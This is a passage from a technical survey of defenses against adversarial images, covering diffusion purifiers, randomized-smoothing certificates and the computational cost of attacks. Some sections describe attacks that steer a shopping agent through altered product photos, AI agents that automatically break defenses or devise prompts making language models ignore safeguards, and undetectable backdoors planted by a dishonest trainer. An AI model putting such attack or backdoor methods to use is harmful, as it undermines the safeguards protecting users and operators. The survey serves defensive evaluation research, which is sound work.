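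### Purifiers for an AI agent's screen

In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reported tests of purifiers placed in front of an AI agent that shops on web pages. Each page shows five products, and the agent must choose the one the user requested. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it instead.

The main tests used 60 pages and allowed clearly visible perturbations, with a budget of 64/255. With a four-step diffusion purifier, the agent was 87.5% accurate against an attacker who did not know about the purifier and 57.5% accurate against one who computed gradients through it. With a simpler two-step purifier, the figures were 85.0% and 50.8%. The researchers then checked the stronger attack on smaller sets of pages.

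| Check | Four-step purifier | Two-step purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, 60 attack steps | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| The same pages, 180 steps and a restart | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 pages, budget 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 10 pages, budget 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 10 pages, budget 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 pages, budget 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

The two-step purifier lost 15 points under the longer attack, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 30. The main attack had therefore not converged, so 50.8% is probably too high. The four-step purifier lost only 2.5 points, but the main attack had barely succeeded on these 20 pages, so they may not represent all 60.

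Accuracy hardly changed between 8/255 and 24/255, which could be a warning sign. But with only ten pages, each page accounts for ten percentage points, so the check could easily miss a modest decline.

The fall at 128/255 is evidence against a complete loss of useful gradients. Random damage probably does not explain it, because the attacker changed only a wrong product's photo, and the undefended agent still had 93.5% accuracy when such a photo was blanked. But the attack starts from a perturbation made for the undefended agent, so part of its success may not depend on gradients through the purifier.

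The fall in accuracy also does not rule out partial masking at smaller budgets, since even a poor gradient may be good enough when the attacker can make very large changes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, which researchers need a metric to measure.

Randomness in scoring was a smaller problem. Rescoring the main attacks with 32 fresh draws changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points. A variant of the four-step purifier with more noise had the highest accuracy under the stronger attack, 80.8%. The researchers rescored that result too, but they report the convergence and budget checks only for the other two purifiers. They describe their figures for diffusion purifiers under this attack as upper bounds.

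### What a pass establishes

An attack that passes all these tests has correct gradients at the points checked, has stopped improving, and does not depend on a few lucky draws for its score. That rules out the most common reasons for false robustness. An attack with a different loss, starting point or kind of perturbation could still succeed, so the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

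Tests can also miss mistakes in how evaluators use an attack. Two of the thirteen evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined passed despite being flawed. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label rather than the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of images.

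Failing a test doesn't prove that a purifier is weak either. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed evaluation to a flawed proof, which gives no reason to believe the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

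## Robustness that can be certified without running an attack

A certificate proves that no change below a stated size can alter the label the system gives a particular image, so it does not depend on the strength of any attack. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that such a proof shows that the label is stable, not that it is right. Certified accuracy at a given radius therefore counts only images that the system labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same within that radius.

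### Randomized smoothing

The proofs that apply to diffusion denoising come from a method called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To label an image x, g adds Gaussian noise many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label:

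g(x) = the class c with the highest P[ f(x + n) = c ], where n has standard deviation σ

Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2. Then g returns the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

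An attacker who changes x by δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a base classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. After the attack, even this classifier gives the original top class with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the top class's share from 90% to 75% at worst, so it still wins the vote. If p is all that the defender knows about f, no larger radius is provable, because f might be this worst case.

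The proof doesn't use gradients and holds even if the base classifier f is random, so f can include a purifier whose gradients vanish, explode or take too much memory to compute. Even an attacker with perfect gradients cannot change the label within the certified radius.

The defender can't calculate p exactly for a large network, so they estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. The procedure abstains if the bound is 1/2 or less. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the bound on p is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ.

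Labelling an image takes fewer copies than certifying it, but with a small sample the vote may be too close for the system to choose a label. With 100 copies, the ImageNet system abstained on 12% of unattacked images. An attacker can cause more abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie. Resubmission also remains a risk because each prediction has up to a 0.1% chance of a sampling error. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one error could reach 63%, although it is far lower when the vote is lopsided.

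### One denoising step

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. A later method, denoised smoothing, cleans each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, without retraining it or the classifier.

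A diffusion model expects an image that it has shrunk by √α and mixed with noise, whereas smoothing only adds noise. The two match if the noisy copy is multiplied by √α at the time step where

σ² = (1 − α) / α

with σ measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale. The denoising network then predicts the noise, and subtracting this prediction gives an estimate of the clean image in a single step.

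The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

| Noise σ | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. They do not mean that an attack would succeed at those distances. More noise extends the certificates to larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Papers usually report the best σ for each radius, whereas an operator has to choose one σ in advance.

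Earlier certified methods had reached at most 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 44.6% at radius 1.0, so the diffusion model improved on them greatly at small radii. At radius 3.0, an earlier method had reached 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% at radius 0.5, or 65.5% after adapting the classifier to denoised images.

They also found that classifiers recognized images better after one denoising step than after the full random chain. One step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. Each step of the full chain adds noise, which destroys information about the original. The model then fills the gaps with invented details that may belong to another class.

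The randomness seems to matter more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tested a deterministic sampler that ran the network 35 times per image. At σ = 1.0, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 53.8% of the images denoised this way, compared with 35.8% after one-step denoising. They did not report certified accuracy for this sampler.

### Why DiffPure has no certificate

DiffPure performs nearly the same operations. Its noising step turns x into √α(x + σn), and its denoising chain and classifier together can serve as the random base classifier f. The theorem would therefore apply to a vote over many DiffPure runs, but DiffPure as deployed purifies the image only once.

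For a single run, the formula for the shifted cloud gives only a minimum probability of the right label. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, σ is about 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. If an unattacked image gets the right label in 99% of runs, it still has at least an 87% chance of the right label after a change of length 0.2. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have a length of 1.74, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to practically zero.

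A vote over a few runs doesn't provide a useful certificate either. If ten runs all agree, the lower bound on p at the same confidence level is only 50.1%, which gives a radius of almost zero. With 100,000 agreeing runs, the radius would be about 0.65. Certifying DiffPure at the usual ℓ∞ budget would therefore take more noise as well as more runs.

### Voting over several reverse runs

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) benefits from random multi-step denoising. It runs the reverse process 40 times on each noisy copy, using different random numbers and ten steps each time, then classifies the 40 results and takes the most common label. Smoothing takes a second vote over the labels of all the noisy copies. Each copy needs 400 passes through the denoising network instead of one.

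More denoising steps raised certified accuracy only with the first vote. Without it, they lowered certified accuracy, as Carlini and colleagues had found. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extra steps produce better but more varied images, some of which belong to the wrong class.

They also analysed the reverse process mathematically. Starting from an attacked image xₐ, an ideal process produces a clean image x with probability density proportional to

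p(x) · exp( −‖x − xₐ‖² / 2σ² )

where p(x) is the density of real images. The process thus favours images that are both realistic and close to the input. This helps to explain why denoising works, but it assumes a nearly perfect diffusion model. The certificates don't depend on that assumption, because they come from the smoothing theorem and the measured votes.

### Certified results since 2023

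In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined diffusion denoising with classifiers already trained for smoothing. This raised the best certified accuracy they knew of on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was over 80% at radius 0.25 and over 70% at radius 0.5.

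Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the single denoising step and retrained the classifier. They searched for noise that led the denoiser and classifier to the wrong label, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares their ImageNet results with earlier ones, using the best σ at each radius.

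| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, one step | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 40 runs and a vote | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, one step | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art but left DensePure out of the comparison. They tested 100 ImageNet images, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so the last two rows are too close to rank. If the two methods are equal, better training of the classifier can replace most of DensePure's extra computation.

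*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ for each image instead of fixing it in advance. One smoothed vote chooses σ and a second classifies the image. The first vote has its own radius, within which the choice of σ cannot change, and the final certificate uses the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, choosing σ per image lowered certified accuracy from 64.4% to 60.6% at radius 0.5 but raised it from 0% to 17.0% at radius 2.0.

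By 2026, some researchers were certifying without noise. A Lipschitz network limits how much its outputs can change for a given change in the input. If that limit is L, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(highest class score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

which takes one pass through the network and has no chance of sampling error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1. That gain is over earlier Lipschitz networks, not over diffusion denoising. The networks need a special design, because the easily computed value of L for an ordinary network is usually too large to give a useful radius.

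Diffusion methods still had an advantage on ImageNet in May 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion pipelines and beats every method in its ImageNet comparison except those pipelines. Other work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a locally linear approximation of the classifier, and *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the votes. A guarantee for the real classifier then also has to account for errors in these approximations.

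### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Most attacks on purifiers use an ℓ∞ budget, whereas these certificates are for ℓ2. If each of d colour values changes by ε, the change has Euclidean length ε√d. An ℓ2 radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a certified ℓ2 radius covers ℓ∞ changes of up to that radius divided by √3072, which is about 55.4. The radius of 0.64 from the earlier example therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.9/255. Covering the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. The top class would then need at least 99.97% of the votes with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1.0 it would need 96%, but the images would be much noisier.

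Few images meet that standard. Sun and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.75, which is just large enough. One-step diffusion denoising with σ = 1.0 reached 7.3%, and their adaptive system reached 8.8%. By comparison, the exact-gradient attacks described earlier left DiffPure with about 45% accuracy at 8/255. A certificate designed for ℓ∞ does better than the converted ones. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255 for a method that tracks the range of values each part of a network can take, though that network's accuracy without an attack was only 48.9%.

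A given ℓ2 radius converts to a smaller ℓ∞ radius on larger images. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of less than one colour level. An ℓ2 radius of 3.0 converts to only about 2/255, half the usual budget.

Changing the type of noise is unlikely to help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the input dimension d grows, just as it does with Gaussian noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, concluded that the noise needed to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius would eventually obscure the image's content. High-resolution images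 tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues note, which weakens that conclusion. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests that a defender might certify larger radii by measuring more about the base classifier, because the limit applies only to certificates based solely on the vote probability.

### Whether such small radii matter

Kassis and colleagues left certified purifiers out of their evaluation. They argue that the guarantees require thousands of samples per image and cover only small ℓ2 changes, which leaves out attacks that exceed the certified radius but that people still cannot see.

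The ℓ∞ figures support much of this objection. So does the low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues, which limits perceptual distance rather than ℓ2 length. Researchers who work on smoothing have conceded similar points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) acknowledges that the method certifies only against small attacks and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds that certified defenses often do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained classifiers do.

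But the certified radius is only a minimum, and an image may stay correctly classified well beyond it. The certificates also cover some conspicuous local changes, even though they do not cover faint ones spread over the whole image. A radius of 1.0, for example, covers a change of 25 levels in each of 100 colour values.

Certified results also cover the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. DiffPure reaches 79.5% accuracy at that budget under Lee and Kim's attack, but a better attack could lower that figure. Carlini and colleagues certified a lower accuracy, 65.5%, for a different system. Apart from the small chance of sampling error, no attack within the budget can reduce the certified figure.

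## Whether the cost of an attack counts as robustness

A defender can concede that adversarial examples exist beyond the certified radius and still argue that finding them takes too much computation. Exact attacks on diffusion purifiers can take hours of computation per image, so the time required might offer some protection even where the purifier is not robust.

### Existence and price

Robustness is a property of the defended function f(g(x)), which is robust at an image x if no change within the budget ε causes a wrong label or, for a random purifier, makes the probability of a wrong label exceed a stated limit. This definition does not depend on how long it takes to find such a change. Security, in the sense used here, is the minimum computation needed, by any method, to find a harmful change when one exists.

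Measured robust accuracy counts both images that have no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation and images for which the attack failed to find one. DiffPure's measured accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% because researchers found a better attack. The defended classifier and the minimum computation needed to attack it stayed the same. The computation used by the best known attack is therefore only an upper bound on that minimum.

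Athalye and colleagues argue that robustness should not be measured by how much time or computation an attack takes. They write that if two defenses are equally robust but one takes one second to attack and the other takes ten, the robustness "has not increased". They also see no point in artificially restricting an attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand iterations. *Keep It Real* likewise holds that making gradients difficult to compute is not genuine robustness.

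Their conclusion follows from the definition of robustness, but it doesn't show that the computation an attack requires never protects a model. An attacker can easily manage a tenfold increase in computation, but no attacker could manage an increase by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

### The case for counting cost

Nearly all encryption in use is secure only because breaking it would take too much computation. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a 128-bit key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Cryptographers don't regard the key's existence as a flaw, because no one has enough computing power to complete the search. By the same reasoning, a purifier could be useful even if every image had an adversarial example, provided that finding one took more computing power than any attacker had.

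Real attackers also have budgets. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, ranks AI models' safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that one model's weakest area cost $24 to break, while two other models withstood every attack costing less than an estimated $14,000. A spammer who needs a million altered images may give up at a price that someone with one valuable target would pay.

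Even so, security research usually assumes a well-resourced attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which concerns defenses for language models, assumes that attacks are "adaptive and computationally heavy" and considers tests that use little computation insufficient. An evaluator who stops early learns only that a successful attack takes more computation than they used.

### How the attacker's cost grows

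In cryptography, a small amount of extra work for the defender creates an enormous amount for the attacker. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES, the standard cipher, raises the number of rounds of computation from 10 to 14 but multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹²⁸.

The corresponding figure for a purifier can be estimated from the usual attack settings. Suppose an attacker takes 100 PGD steps and averages each gradient over 20 purifications. With checkpointing, each gradient costs about as much as four forward runs: one to save the images, one to repeat the steps, and about two for the backward pass. The total is

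100 × 20 × 4 = 8,000 purifications

The factor of four is approximate. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* found that checkpointing doubled the time of ordinary backpropagation, which would make the factor closer to six and the total closer to 12,000.

The number of denoising steps does not appear in this total. Doubling the length of the chain makes each purification take twice as long for both the defender and the attacker, so the ratio between their computing times stays the same. A ratio of 8,000 is about the number of possible 13-bit keys.

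The ratio also compares one attack with one purification, but a defender must purify every input. A service that purifies a million images a day uses 125 times as much computation on them as an attacker uses on one image. If the defender takes a vote over ten purifications and the attack settings stay the same, the ratio of the attacker's computation to the defender's computation per input falls from 8,000 to 800.

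A longer chain would burden the attacker disproportionately if it also made the gradients noisier. Hill and colleagues argued for something like this when they claimed that chaos protects their energy-based purifier. Suppose the gradient of a single run grows by a factor of e^λ at each of K steps, while the gradient of the average stays about the same size. Averaging M runs reduces the error by √M, so the attacker needs roughly

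M ≈ e^(2λK)

runs for a useful gradient. With λ = 0.01 and K = 1,500, that is about 10¹³ runs. Doubling K would double the defender's work and square the number of runs.

This would be a gap like those in cryptography, but no one has demonstrated it for a purifier. MEFA reduced a retrained version of Hill and colleagues' purifier to 6% accuracy with only 20 runs per gradient. The formula also applies only to attackers who differentiate through the whole chain. SPSA avoids those exploding derivatives because it estimates slopes from the system's outputs.

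### Measured costs

The table gives the cost per image. The first four rows are for ImageNet and come from *Keep It Real*. The last two are for CIFAR-10 and come from MEFA's experiments with 510 images, which used four workstations with three small graphics cards each. These two figures count all twelve cards as running throughout, so the true figures may be lower.

| Computation | Graphics card | Time per image |
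|---|---|---|
| Classification without a purifier | RTX 3090 | 0.005 seconds |
| Purification by compression (CRDR) | RTX 3090 | 0.015 seconds |
| Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier | RTX 3090 | Over 36 seconds |
| Attack on a nine-step version of that purifier | A100 | 1.5 hours |
| Exact attack on the energy-based purifier, 1,500 steps | RTX A2000 | Up to 2.5 card-hours |
| Exact attack on DiffPure, 100 steps | RTX A2000 | Up to 5 card-hours |

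The full attack experiments took 4.5 days on the energy-based purifier and 9 days on DiffPure, although the energy-based purifier's chain is fifteen times as long. The size of the network that runs at each step evidently affects attack time as much as the number of steps does.

Diffusion purification makes attacks far more expensive. An attack on the undefended classifier with 100 PGD steps needs about 300 classifier runs, which take 1.5 seconds at the speed in the table. An exact attack on Lee and Kim's full purifier would need 8,000 purifications of 36 seconds each. That would take 80 hours on the same card, nearly 200,000 times as long. At an assumed rental price of one dollar an hour, the attack would cost $80 per image.

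The defender needs far more computing time to achieve this increase. *Keep It Real* reports that the diffusion purifier takes more than 7,200 times as long as plain classification, while the compression model and classifier together take four times as long. An operator would have to run the purifier on every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine other defenses that do extra computation on each input, adjusting the input or the network while the system is in use. None made the underlying classifier significantly more robust, and some made it both less robust and slower.

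Heavy computation also hinders evaluators more than attackers. An attacker may need only one image, but an evaluator who wants a margin of error of about four percentage points needs about 500. In *Keep It Real*, attacking 64 images with exact gradients took two days on two A100 GPUs, and the failed attempt to imitate the diffusion purifier with a U-Net took about 2,000 more GPU-hours. Because evaluation takes this much computation, researchers run short attacks on few images, so a computationally demanding purifier can gain a good reputation without offering much protection.

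### Cheaper routes to the same result

The figure of 8,000 purifications is for one way of attacking, and an attacker will choose whichever working attack takes the least compute. MEFA plots the loss for one example image, and the loss levels off after about 20 attack steps. If that were typical, stopping there would reduce the number of purifications to 1,600. Attacking with the surrogate process takes less than a quarter of the time of the exact attack and leaves DiffPure's accuracy only about eight points higher.

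Sometimes the attack that needs less computation is also the stronger one, as with the single-round attack on repeated JPEG compression in *Keep It Real*. Accuracy under this attack was 5.5% when the defense compressed each image once, 7.0% when it did so ten times, and 7.1% when it did so fifty times. Going from one round to fifty multiplied the defender's work by fifty but raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, and it did not lengthen the attacker's gradient calculation.

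Attackers can also reuse their work. In the transfer tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, images prepared against a purifier with three denoising steps fooled the classifier behind DiffPure 64% of the time. DiffPure takes 150 steps on ImageNet, so each gradient used to prepare those images passed through about one fiftieth as many steps. An attacker who finds one perturbation that works on many images can spread the computation further. *Keep It Real* notes that earlier researchers found such universal perturbations for ordinary classifiers. The amount of computation per image is therefore meaningful only if the attacker has to start again for each image.

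Encryption protects against reuse of an attack better than DiffPure does, because breaking one randomly chosen key does not help break the next. DiffPure draws fresh noise for each input, but its network and noise distribution stay the same. An attacker who finds a change to the input that works for most draws doesn't need to know which noise comes next.

Falling prices for computation weaken the protection too. If the price halves every two years, an $80 attack will cost $10 after six years, while the value of a successful attack may not have changed. Purification will also cost an eighth as much, but the operator would have to spend the whole saving on more computation to keep the attack at $80. A cipher designer can offset the same fall by adding three bits to the key.

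### AI agents that break defenses

An attack takes skilled work as well as GPU time. Someone has to read the defense's code, find out why the gradient fails and write a better attack. For many published defenses, this work has probably cost more than the computation.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how much of the work of attacking defenses AI agents could do. They collected 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 that teachers of the subject had rewritten as clean exercises. An agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to produce adversarial versions of the images within the usual perturbation budget. It succeeded if it reduced the defense's accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. Agents had unlimited attempts and computing time.

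The agents worked in stages. The best agent on the published code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack succeeded on 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient but never worked out how to repair it. Once, it replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

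These attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Another agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the published implementations. The two sets contain different defenses, so differences in robustness may explain some of the gap, but much of it seems to come from disorganized or outdated code. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Such code makes an attack more expensive without making the defense more robust.

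Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version of the benchmark published in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations and 79% of the exercises, while a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Those models are now well over a year old, so current agents would probably score higher. The benchmark includes defenses that researchers had already broken, although giving an agent the paper describing the attack did not significantly improve its results.

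Agents have since begun to design attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed an attack algorithm, tested it and built on the results without human help. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods for making language models ignore their safeguards or follow planted instructions. The paper argues that every evaluation of a defense should include at least this kind of automated search. It did not test image purifiers, but if the approach also works against them, the cost of expert labour will do little to protect them.

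### Theory in which hardness protects a classifier

Finding the exact robust accuracy of a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This does not protect ordinary images, because NP-hardness concerns the most difficult cases. PGD finds adversarial examples for most images on an undefended classifier within seconds. Cryptography, by contrast, needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key.

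Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a classification task with that kind of protection. It uses digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce but anyone can check. In a simple version, every genuine input carries a signature of its own content, and the classifier rejects inputs whose signature doesn't match. An attacker with unlimited computing power can change the content and forge a new signature within the permitted budget, but one limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size) cannot do so unless the signature scheme is insecure.

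In this task, adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. The result depends on a trusted source that signs the data, whereas a purifier usually receives unsigned photographs. Garg and colleagues also proved, conversely, that such a gap can exist only if some problems in NP are hard on average. A purifier with such protection would therefore have to depend on a hard problem, even if its designers had not identified it.

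Computational hardness can also work against the defender. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) described a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it. An efficient algorithm can learn to classify ordinary inputs, but a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that learn only from statistical averages over the data, cannot learn to classify robustly. In a follow-up with Lee, they obtained a similar result for all efficient algorithms, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. These turn a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one.

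*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attack can be hard for outsiders but easy for someone with inside knowledge. A dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to build a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close by. The trainer can find these examples easily with a secret key. Without the key, finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, and efficient tests that only query the classifier cannot distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

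None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reported that the result came with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The first result by Bubeck and colleagues needs no unproved assumption for the class of algorithms it covers. The others assume that breaking a signature scheme or pseudorandom generator takes more than polynomial time. The refutation does not contradict these assumptions, because a running time such as 2^√n is more than polynomial but less than exponential.

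### What a purifier would have to show

To claim the kind of protection cryptography offers, designers would need a setting, such as the chain length or the amount of noise, that increases the attacker's computation much faster than the defender's. They would have to show this for typical images rather than the hardest ones to attack, and for every method of attack, including shortened chains, transferred images and searches without gradients. Timing one attack cannot establish this, because a faster attack may exist.

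Cryptographers usually support such claims with a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the system could also solve a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. No purifier described here has such a proof. It is also unclear where the hard problem would come from, since a white-box attacker knows the networks and can sample as much noise as needed.

Designers could make a more modest claim about how much compute an attack requires. They would report the known attack that needs the least compute, how much it needs, its success rate, whether its results transfer to other images, and how much compute the purifier uses per input. An operator could then weigh the compute required against what an attacker stands to gain, and repeat the comparison as attacks and hardware improve. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the exact attack takes at most about five hours per image on a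 small graphics card and succeeds on more than half of the images.
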